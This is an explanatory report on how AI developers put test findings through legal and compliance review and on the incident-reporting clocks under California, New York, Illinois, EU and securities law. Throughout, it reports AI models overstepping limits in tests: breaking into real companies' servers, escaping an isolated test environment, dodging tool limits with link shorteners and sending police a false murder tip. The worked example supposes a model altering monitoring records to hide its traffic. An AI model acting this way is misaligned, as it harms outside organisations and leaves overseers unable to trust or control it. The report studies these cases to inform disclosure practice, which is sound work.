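# How AI developers route test findings that may concern regulators through legal and compliance review before disclosure

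## What the practice is and why the order of disclosure matters

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before and after release. Most results stay with the engineers or go into a published safety report. Some matter to people outside the company, such as a government entitled to a report, a business whose servers an AI system broke into during the test, or investors valuing the company. Legal and compliance review takes place after a tester notices such a result and before the company tells anyone outside. Lawyers and compliance staff work out whether any law requires a report, who must receive it and by when, and what the company can accurately and safely include.

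This step became publicly controversial in 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into the computers of real organisations during tests. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such an incident. Some state laws and the European Union's AI Act set deadlines for reporting certain serious incidents. Many incidents fall outside these laws, and the company then decides whom to tell, when, and how much to disclose.

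### What developers test for, and who does the testing

Testers want to know both what a model can do and what it will do. One way to test hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a tester hides a piece of secret information on a machine in a practice network and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first cybersecurity tests to February 2025, with a set of 40 such exercises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since added tests of whether a model can find previously unknown software flaws. Its testers run these exercises without the usual safeguards against misuse to measure the underlying model. This makes the tests more informative, but also more dangerous if the practice network turns out to be connected to the real internet.

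To test behaviour, researchers put a model through simulated situations and watch for misconduct. Anthropic (2026) described on its Alignment Science blog simulations with models from six developers, including its own. The researchers looked for harmful compliance, where the model carries out a harmful request, and agentic misalignment, where the model acts on its own aims. A researcher at one company can therefore find troubling behaviour in a rival's model, which makes the rival another party that may need to be told.

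A red team tries to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Its members may work for the developer, for an outside firm such as Irregular, which builds practice networks and helps to run the exercises, or for an independent evaluator such as METR. Governments also run tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own testing in which the Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Because the finding came from a government body, Anthropic's lawyers had no say in whether a government would learn of it.

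### What lawyers and compliance staff each do

Legal counsel are in-house or outside lawyers whose client is the company. When a red team reports a finding, they advise on whether the event meets a statute's definition of a reportable incident and whether the test breached a contract or somebody's privacy. They also advise on whether the statement the press office wants to publish is true, whether it will still be true a week later, and whether an injured party could use it in court. Attorney–client privilege may protect this advice. It lets a client keep confidential communications out of legal proceedings if they were made to get or give legal advice.

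Compliance staff keep a list of the laws and promises that bind the company and manage its reporting deadlines. When a finding comes in, they establish when the reporting clock started, get missing facts from engineers, file the report and keep proof of filing. The reporting clock is the time that a law or policy allows for a report, counted from a defined event such as discovery. Many compliance staff are not lawyers, and their work is not confidential merely because it concerns law.

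Under pressure, lawyers and compliance officers can disagree about when to disclose. A lawyer worried about a future lawsuit has reason to wait until the facts are firm, because an early statement that turns out wrong may hurt the company later. A compliance officer with a deadline has reason to report what the company knows now and correct it afterwards, since a late report may itself be a violation. If one person holds both jobs, this useful disagreement may be lost.

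It is doubtful how many organisations have worked out these roles for AI. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh makes the point in an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association: Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that many organisations have tested plans for cyber attacks, but that not many have updated them to handle AI incidents. He is writing about organisations in general, and the leading AI developers may be better prepared. Still, the US standards agency counts the division of labour among its unfinished business. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which follows a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists as future work clarifying responsibilities across developers, deployers and users. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the current US administration's term for advanced AI.)

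### Four kinds of finding

Some findings concern harm caused by the test itself. In one of Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

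A dangerous ability is different because it may not have harmed anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, so the episode also involved harm. But a government would plausibly have wanted to know about the ability even if the models had not entered another company's systems.

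Other findings concern safeguards that failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. The company judged the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. Other failures are more serious. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that in tests Claude Opus 4.6 assisted with chemical weapon development, which safety training is meant to prevent.

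Finally, a test record can contradict something the company has already told the public. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three break-ins, the earliest in April. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a batch that the review had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrected the count on 9 September. The July announcement had included a note that it reflected the company's current understanding, but from the day its staff identified the fourth case, Anthropic knew that its published count was wrong.

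The work of review depends on the kind of finding. If the finding involves harm, there is someone to warn. If it concerns an ability of the model, the developer may need to tell a government confidentially, because publishing the details could help people misuse that ability. If it contradicts a claim the developer has made, the developer needs to correct the claim, and the correction will look worse the longer it is delayed.

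### Whom to tell first

A company may disclose a finding to authorities, affected parties, evaluators, investors or the public. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. Doing one of these does not fulfil the others, and the order in which a company does them can change the outcome.

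Victims have a strong claim to be told before the public, because they may need to fix a security weakness. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published three days later, though by then it had reached only two of them. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion, and without the company's message they might have kept using passwords that a model had already extracted. When Anthropic published a further set of cases in October, it left out the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

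Whether to tell authorities before the public is a more sensitive question. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was therefore both an affected party and an arm of government. OpenAI emailed the agency's address for public security reports, but this did not promptly inform the rest of the government. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, the agency's security staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not know for nine days. Government staff meanwhile worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. In its October cases, some of which involved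 US government websites, Anthropic notified each agency and also briefed the White House.

Involving an evaluator before public disclosure can make the public account more accurate. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. If it had prepared them before 30 July, its first public count would presumably have been four.

To keep disclosure fair to investors, securities law generally stops a listed company from giving important news to favoured shareholders before everyone else. A private warning to one large investor can therefore create a legal problem of its own.

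A journalist sometimes determines the order of disclosure. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Three intervals

Complaints about slow disclosure tend to run together three stretches of time with different causes:

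- **From event to detection.** This depends on how closely the company monitors its tests.
- **From detection to internal escalation.** Escalation means passing the finding to people with the authority to act on it, such as security leads, counsel and compliance staff. It depends on whether testers recognise what they have and know where to send it.
- **From escalation to outside notice.** Legal and compliance review happens here.

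A case from Philadelphia shows why the distinction matters. On 18 July 2026, while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, the Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the city's police a made-up witness tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. But 72 of the 81 days between the tip and its disclosure passed before Anthropic discovered it, so legal review could not have caused that part of the delay. The other nine days included both escalation and review, and the published dates do not show how long each took.

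Reports give two figures for the delay in disclosing the Australian breach. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story about Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long, puts it at nearly three months. Fischer and Presta put it at a month. Both are right because they count from different dates. OpenAI's email went out 83 days after the break-in of 19 June and 29 days after 12 August, the date by which its security team had documented the incident internally. The shorter figure is much closer to the time internal review took, though it too may include some time for escalation.

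### The dispute over review

Reviewing a finding before disclosing it reduces the risk that a hurried statement will be false, reveal personal data that the company has no right to publish, or tell attackers which system to try next. Anthropic's miscount is a mild example of the first risk. Anthropic explained that, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed the batch containing the fourth case. But moving quickly also meant that the company sent its warnings three days after identifying the first three break-ins. Another month of checking would have left those organisations waiting longer for a warning.

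Critics reply that review gives a company both the time and the motive to say less. A candid incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this information is enormously valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, and could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face break-in has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. A competent lawyer will see the legal risk, and the easiest ways to reduce it are delay, vague wording and silence.

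In an Australian case, OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Its account attributes the delay to the unfinished investigation and does not mention legal advice. The episode is therefore good evidence that internal review can delay a true and useful warning, but it shows little about the role of lawyers. Suppression is harder to document than delay, because when a company successfully conceals a finding, outsiders have no dates to compare.

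OpenAI's admission also suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A short first notice to a victim ("our model got into your server, by this route, on this date") needs much less checking than a full public report on causes. Much of the disagreement is about whether the notice has to wait for the report.

### Where "before any external disclosure" stops

A company cannot require legal and compliance review before every disclosure. In an emergency, there may be almost no time for review. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, allows 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A company also cannot require staff to get its lawyers' permission before making legally protected whistleblower reports to the authorities. Outside testers, journalists, and victims with their own server logs may also disclose a problem before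 the company does.

Developers can also stop the harm without waiting for review. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its staff first saw transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet, and before it had confirmed any break-ins.

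## What AI incident-reporting laws require and when their clocks start

No general US federal statute requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour they discover in testing. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a developer may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the finding also involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific reporting rule. When they wrote in September, a bill that would require companies to report attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight was pending in Congress.

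Three US states and the European Union impose specific reporting duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report incidents since August 2025, and regulators gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Under each law, reviewers have to decide whether a finding fits the definition of a reportable incident and when the reporting clock started. The American definitions are so narrow that a break-in during a test will usually fall outside them. If a finding does fit, New York and Illinois allow only three days to report it.

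### Which events count in California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must report incidents, but some of the law's other duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

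Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of these events is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
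- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

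A model that breaks into a company's servers during a test and reads the customer database may have carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, and its developer may have lost control of it. But if nobody is injured and the damage is far below a billion dollars, deception of the developer is the only event on the list that could make the break-in reportable.

Researchers deliberately build tests to see whether a model will lie to its overseers, and without the exclusion for evaluations, a test that elicited such lying could trigger a duty to report it. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. A capture-the-flag exercise is designed to elicit hacking, so if a model in one unexpectedly falsified its activity logs to hide what it was doing, the developer's lawyers would have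 trouble arguing that the exclusion applied. A test plan written beforehand would be the best evidence of what the evaluation was designed to elicit.

The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 provides no method for measuring that increase. Lawyers can explain the phrase, but they need engineers to judge whether a model that hid one command from a monitor could plausibly hide something much worse.

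Legislators narrowed the law through amendments to address opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last weeks, the amendments restricted certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

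The following summer, California officials said that the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader law, which the governor vetoed, and he regards the narrowing as a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), calls SB 53 a critical first step but says that getting the government enough information on serious incidents is one of California's remaining tasks.

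### What a California developer must file

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent risk, and most of the definition of such an incident requires harm that has already happened. The rule therefore mainly covers dangers that continue after someone has been injured, and deceptive models that are still running. It might not cover a model that is about to disable a hospital's equipment but has not yet injured or deceived anyone. A sensible lawyer would still advise the company to disclose that danger,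 but would have to base the advice on something other than SB 53.

The report can be short, but it must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A compliance officer could probably get most of this from an engineer in an afternoon. Explaining why the incident qualifies is harder, because the company must state in writing a legal conclusion about its own conduct. If the company learns more later, it may file an amended report.

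The codified law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records act, so a journalist cannot get one through a records request. But Cal OES and the state attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

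Members of the public, as well as developers, can report incidents through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A victim who finds a model's traces in its server logs could therefore report to the state before the developer's lawyers have decided whether the incident meets the legal definition.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing, large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use matters because developers use their strongest models before releasing them, for instance to write code. Before late amendments, the bill would have required public disclosure about these assessments, but the final version makes the summaries confidential.

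Under SB 53, the state is more likely to learn of a dangerous ability that has harmed nobody from a developer's summaries of its internal-use risk assessments than from an incident report. But the developer must summarise "any assessment" only if it has made one, and the law does not define internal use, so it is unclear whether a red-team exercise on an unreleased model counts. If a large developer later releases the model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must then keep the unredacted text for five years.

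SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They may not mislead people about whether they are following it. Part of a large developer's internal process for handling serious findings is therefore a public commitment, which SB 53 requires the company to follow.

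The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that none of its models has ever evaded its monitoring, and a month later its red team discovers one that did. The announcement was probably lawful at the time, but repeating it after the discovery would be much harder to defend. The ban does not expressly require the developer to correct the original announcement, but whoever drafts the company's next statement needs to know about the finding.

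### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word. It lists the same events, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception. It also bans the same kinds of false statement. Unlike California's law, it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. This could matter for test findings, because the Act covers any model on sale nationwide but may not cover an unreleased model built and tested entirely in California.

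New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

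Summaries of the Act can mislead readers about what starts the clock and which deadlines apply. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that the 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, and describes it as running only from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A compliance officer who relied on that description would miss the more demanding trigger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's separate deadlines for incidents of different severity, but New York's current text also has separate deadlines.

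Illinois kept the definitions but removed one of the triggers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the 72 hours run only from when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief, regardless of when the company decides that an incident has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert on the law the governor signed on 6 July 2026, confirms the 72-hour and 24-hour limits and advises developers to build a detection and reporting process that can meet them.

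In Illinois, the developer must send the report to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalties. In California and New York, the report goes first to an agency, which may pass it on. A company's lawyers will also notice that an Illinois filing gives the company's own explanation of why the incident qualifies directly to the official who could sue it.

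From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor must check whether the company has complied with the law's framework requirements and assess its internal controls. The framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor will look at the company's review process.

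In both New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the prospect of a public enforcement action is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. Neither law lets private individuals sue over a violation. Smaller developers must also report, but neither law's penalty clause mentions them.

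A report to one state does not satisfy the others. But under all three laws, if the state designates a federal standard as equivalent or stricter, a developer can declare that it will follow that standard instead. In Illinois, an eligible federal regime must also include independent audits.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. These are roughly the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

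This threshold is far lower than California's. A single death is enough, rather than 50 victims, and the model's contribution can be indirect. But the definition still requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses and dangerous abilities that a red team discovers and contains.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Article does not set a number of days. For that, developers look to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law-firm briefing on the Commission's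 reporting template, sets out the deadlines for an initial report:

| Type of harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying-out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

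Developers have more time to report a death than to report a hacked server, possibly because the deadlines are based on how quickly the authorities could do something useful. A failing power grid or an intruder inside a network may still be doing damage, and a warning can limit it.

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) does not list such breaches as a kind of harm. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that an intrusion is not a serious incident unless it leads to one of the listed harms. A signatory would find that argument harder to make because it has committed to a specific deadline for these breaches.

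An initial report has to cover seven things, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do
7. what, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do

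If the provider does not yet have some of this information, it records that fact and files anyway. It can submit a root-cause analysis later, along with any related patterns from its monitoring, which may include data on near misses. The provider then updates the authorities every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

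The Code thus separates the first notice of an incident from the full explanation. After the Australian breach, OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A provider following the Code would have to do that for any serious incident.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but that the Commission could not demand information, require access to a model or order a recall until a year later. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The power to demand information is directly relevant to internal review because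 the AI Office can ask a company what it knew about an incident and when.

### What starts each clock

| Law | The clock starts when the developer… | Time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | discovers the critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours |
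| Illinois, SB 315 | learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | becomes aware of its model's involvement, if it knows or reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |

California's trigger leaves the most room for slow review because SB 53 does not define "discovering". A company could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only once it understands that the event meets the definition, which might be weeks after a tester first saw the log. The state could answer that the company discovered the incident when it discovered the event, and that the 15 days are for deciding whether the event meets the definition. The state's reading is closer to ordinary English, but the wording does not settle the question.

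New York's triggers are joined by "or", and the safe course is to count from whichever comes first. Counting from the later one would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless, because nobody determines that an incident has occurred before learning facts that support that conclusion. This question does not arise in Illinois.

"Reasonable belief" is an objective test of what a reasonable person would conclude from the facts the developer has, whether or not the general counsel has concluded it yet. This is the main reason the clock may keep running during a slow internal review, when the company already has the facts but has not agreed on a view.

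The state laws also do not specify whose knowledge counts. Courts commonly treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. If a court did so here, the 72 hours could begin when a red-team member understood the log, and would include the time spent passing the finding up to counsel. If the tester waited over a long weekend to report the finding, the whole period could pass before any lawyer heard of it.

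None of these clocks starts before the company notices the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Even if that event had met one of the definitions, those days would not have counted toward a reporting deadline.

The European reporting clock can start earlier than the American ones because a provider only has to know about a harm and reasonably suspect that its model caused it. The clock starts even if engineers have not yet proved the link.

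A quick review by counsel and engineers may still legitimately find that there was nothing to report, because nobody was injured or the "deception" was a logging fault. Filing needlessly has drawbacks. In Illinois, for example, the company would be voluntarily giving the attorney general an account of its own failures. But if the facts do support a reasonable belief, further investigation does not extend the deadline. All three states accept amended reports, so a company can file what it knows and correct it later.

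### A worked example

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, staff at a large frontier developer learn from a log that a model entered an outside company's system during a test of its hacking ability. The model copied some customer records, and there is no sign of physical injury. The developer does part of its work on the model in New York, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and already offers a version of the model in Europe.

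Nobody stole the model's weights. The damage is far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk has materialised. The developer may have lost control of the model, but no death or injury followed. If the model simply went through a misconfigured connection, it did not deceive its developer either, so no report is due under the state definitions. This is consistent with what California officials concluded about Hugging Face.

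In a variation of this case, the same log shows that the model altered the records that the developer's monitoring software reads, so that its traffic looked like part of the exercise. This is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and the test was not designed to elicit it. If the engineers think the deception would also work in far more dangerous settings, there is a reasonable case that it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. All three state laws would then apply.

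The European analysis differs. The incident caused no death and probably no serious harm to health or property, but the theft of customer records might involve a breach of data-protection duties, which protect a fundamental right. The intrusion may also be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, whether or not the model deceived anyone. The incident could still be reportable even though the model was being tested, because, as act legal points out, the Code's obligations apply across a model's whole lifecycle.

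If the developer had all the relevant facts at 09:00 on Monday, these are the possible deadlines:

| Rule | Applies if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour rule in all three states | a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 |
| EU Code, 2 days | the break-in seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | Wednesday 3 February |
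| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | the facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 |
| EU Code, 5 days | it was a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 February |
| EU Code, 10 days | somebody died | Thursday 11 February |
| California, 15 days | it was a critical safety incident | Tuesday 16 February |
| EU Code, 15 days | it infringed fundamental rights, or seriously harmed health, property or the environment | Tuesday 16 February |

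None of these rules requires the developer to warn the company whose system the model entered, though other laws may.

Some of these deadlines change if staff discover the facts at different times. If staff see only the break-in on Monday, and an engineer finds the altered monitoring records at 15:00 on Wednesday, nobody has grounds to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred until then. The New York and Illinois deadline becomes 15:00 on Saturday 6 February, and California's becomes 18 February. The five-day European deadline does not change, because the developer knew about its model's role in the break-in on Monday.

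Suppose instead that everything was in the log on Monday 1 February, but counsel spend a week on the definition and conclude on Monday 8 February that the event qualifies. The New York and Illinois deadlines passed on 4 February, because the developer already had sufficient facts on 1 February. Counsel would be wrong to count from their own decision, which would put the New York deadline on 11 February. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, the European deadline passed on 6 February. Only the California report can still arrive on time.

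## Other legal duties that a test finding can trigger

A break-in that no AI statute covers may still fall under laws that apply to all kinds of companies. These laws give investors, customers, people whose data leaks and opponents in court rights to information a company holds. Different events trigger the duties. Some have deadlines of hours or days, while others apply immediately and have no fixed deadline.

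### What investors are entitled to know

US securities law depends heavily on whether a fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and magnitude. A $200,000 repair bill is immaterial to a company worth hundreds of billions, even if the company is certain to pay it, but a 5% chance that a newly found flaw will force the company to withdraw its main product may well be material. Lawyers need engineers to estimate the probability and finance staff to estimate the cost.

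A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The duty must come from something else, such as a filing rule, a sale of shares, or an earlier statement that would mislead investors without the new fact.

Anthropic, a listed company since November 2026, was preparing to sell shares throughout the summer's incidents. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files before offering shares to the public. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October. A company is liable to buyers for material errors and omissions in this document, even honest ones, so it has to amend the text when its assessments change.

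One of those assessments concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what successive versions of the company's prospectus say about it. Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Yet in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety report assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus looked ahead to future models. An investor could easily read them as a contradiction, so the same reviewer should see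 both texts before either is published.

### The four-business-day cybersecurity filing

A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The filing covers the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company's finances and operations.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure deadline runs from the company's own determination that an incident is material, a trigger that Illinois left out of its AI law. To limit stalling, the SEC rule requires the company to make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The company can take time to find out what happened, but it cannot postpone the meeting at which it would have to decide whether the incident is material.

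The rule doesn't fit AI tests well. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's own information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. When Claude entered a third party's database through a misconfigured connection, the data at risk belonged to the third party, which might have had to file if it was a listed company. If a listed developer's model exploited a flaw to escape the developer's own test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July, the developer would find it harder to argue that its own systems were never in jeopardy.

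The company may leave technical details out of its disclosure if publishing them would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. If an incident outside the definition leads to lawsuits or lost customers, investors may still learn of it later in a quarterly report.

### Who may hear before the market does

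Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") is the SEC rule against giving material news to selected market participants first. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General rule regarding selective disclosure* lists four groups: brokers and dealers, investment advisers and large institutional managers, investment companies, and shareholders who will foreseeably trade on the information. If a company intentionally tells any of them something material, it must tell the public at the same time.

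A company that discloses information by accident must publish it promptly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) sets the outer limit at 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure, or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange if that is later. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic.

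Whether the rule applies also depends on who is speaking. FindLaw's *New SEC Regulation Targets Selective Disclosure by Public Companies* lists directors, executive officers, investor and public relations staff, and others who regularly talk to market professionals or shareholders. That list includes a chief executive who calls another company's chief executive, but usually not an engineer who sends a security warning to the other company's engineers.

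Applied to the people who might hear about a test finding, the rule gives these results:

| Recipient | Does Regulation FD restrict telling them first? |
|---|---|
| An organisation whose server a model entered | No, unless it is a securities firm or a shareholder likely to trade on the news |
| A government agency acting as a regulator | No |
| An outside evaluator | No, unless it also belongs to one of the four groups |
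| The developer's lawyers, bankers and accountants | No, because they owe it a duty of trust or confidence |
| A fund manager | Yes, unless the manager expressly agrees to keep the news confidential |
| A business partner that owns shares | Yes, if it will foreseeably trade on the news and has not agreed to keep it confidential |

Anthropic's registration statement describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as primarily strategic business partners, so Regulation FD is a real concern when the company shares findings with partners. A partner that runs Anthropic's models or supplies its computers might need an early warning about a security flaw, but a shareholder could use the same warning to decide when to sell. An express promise of confidentiality solves the Regulation FD problem, and lawyers can prepare the wording before they have any finding to share.

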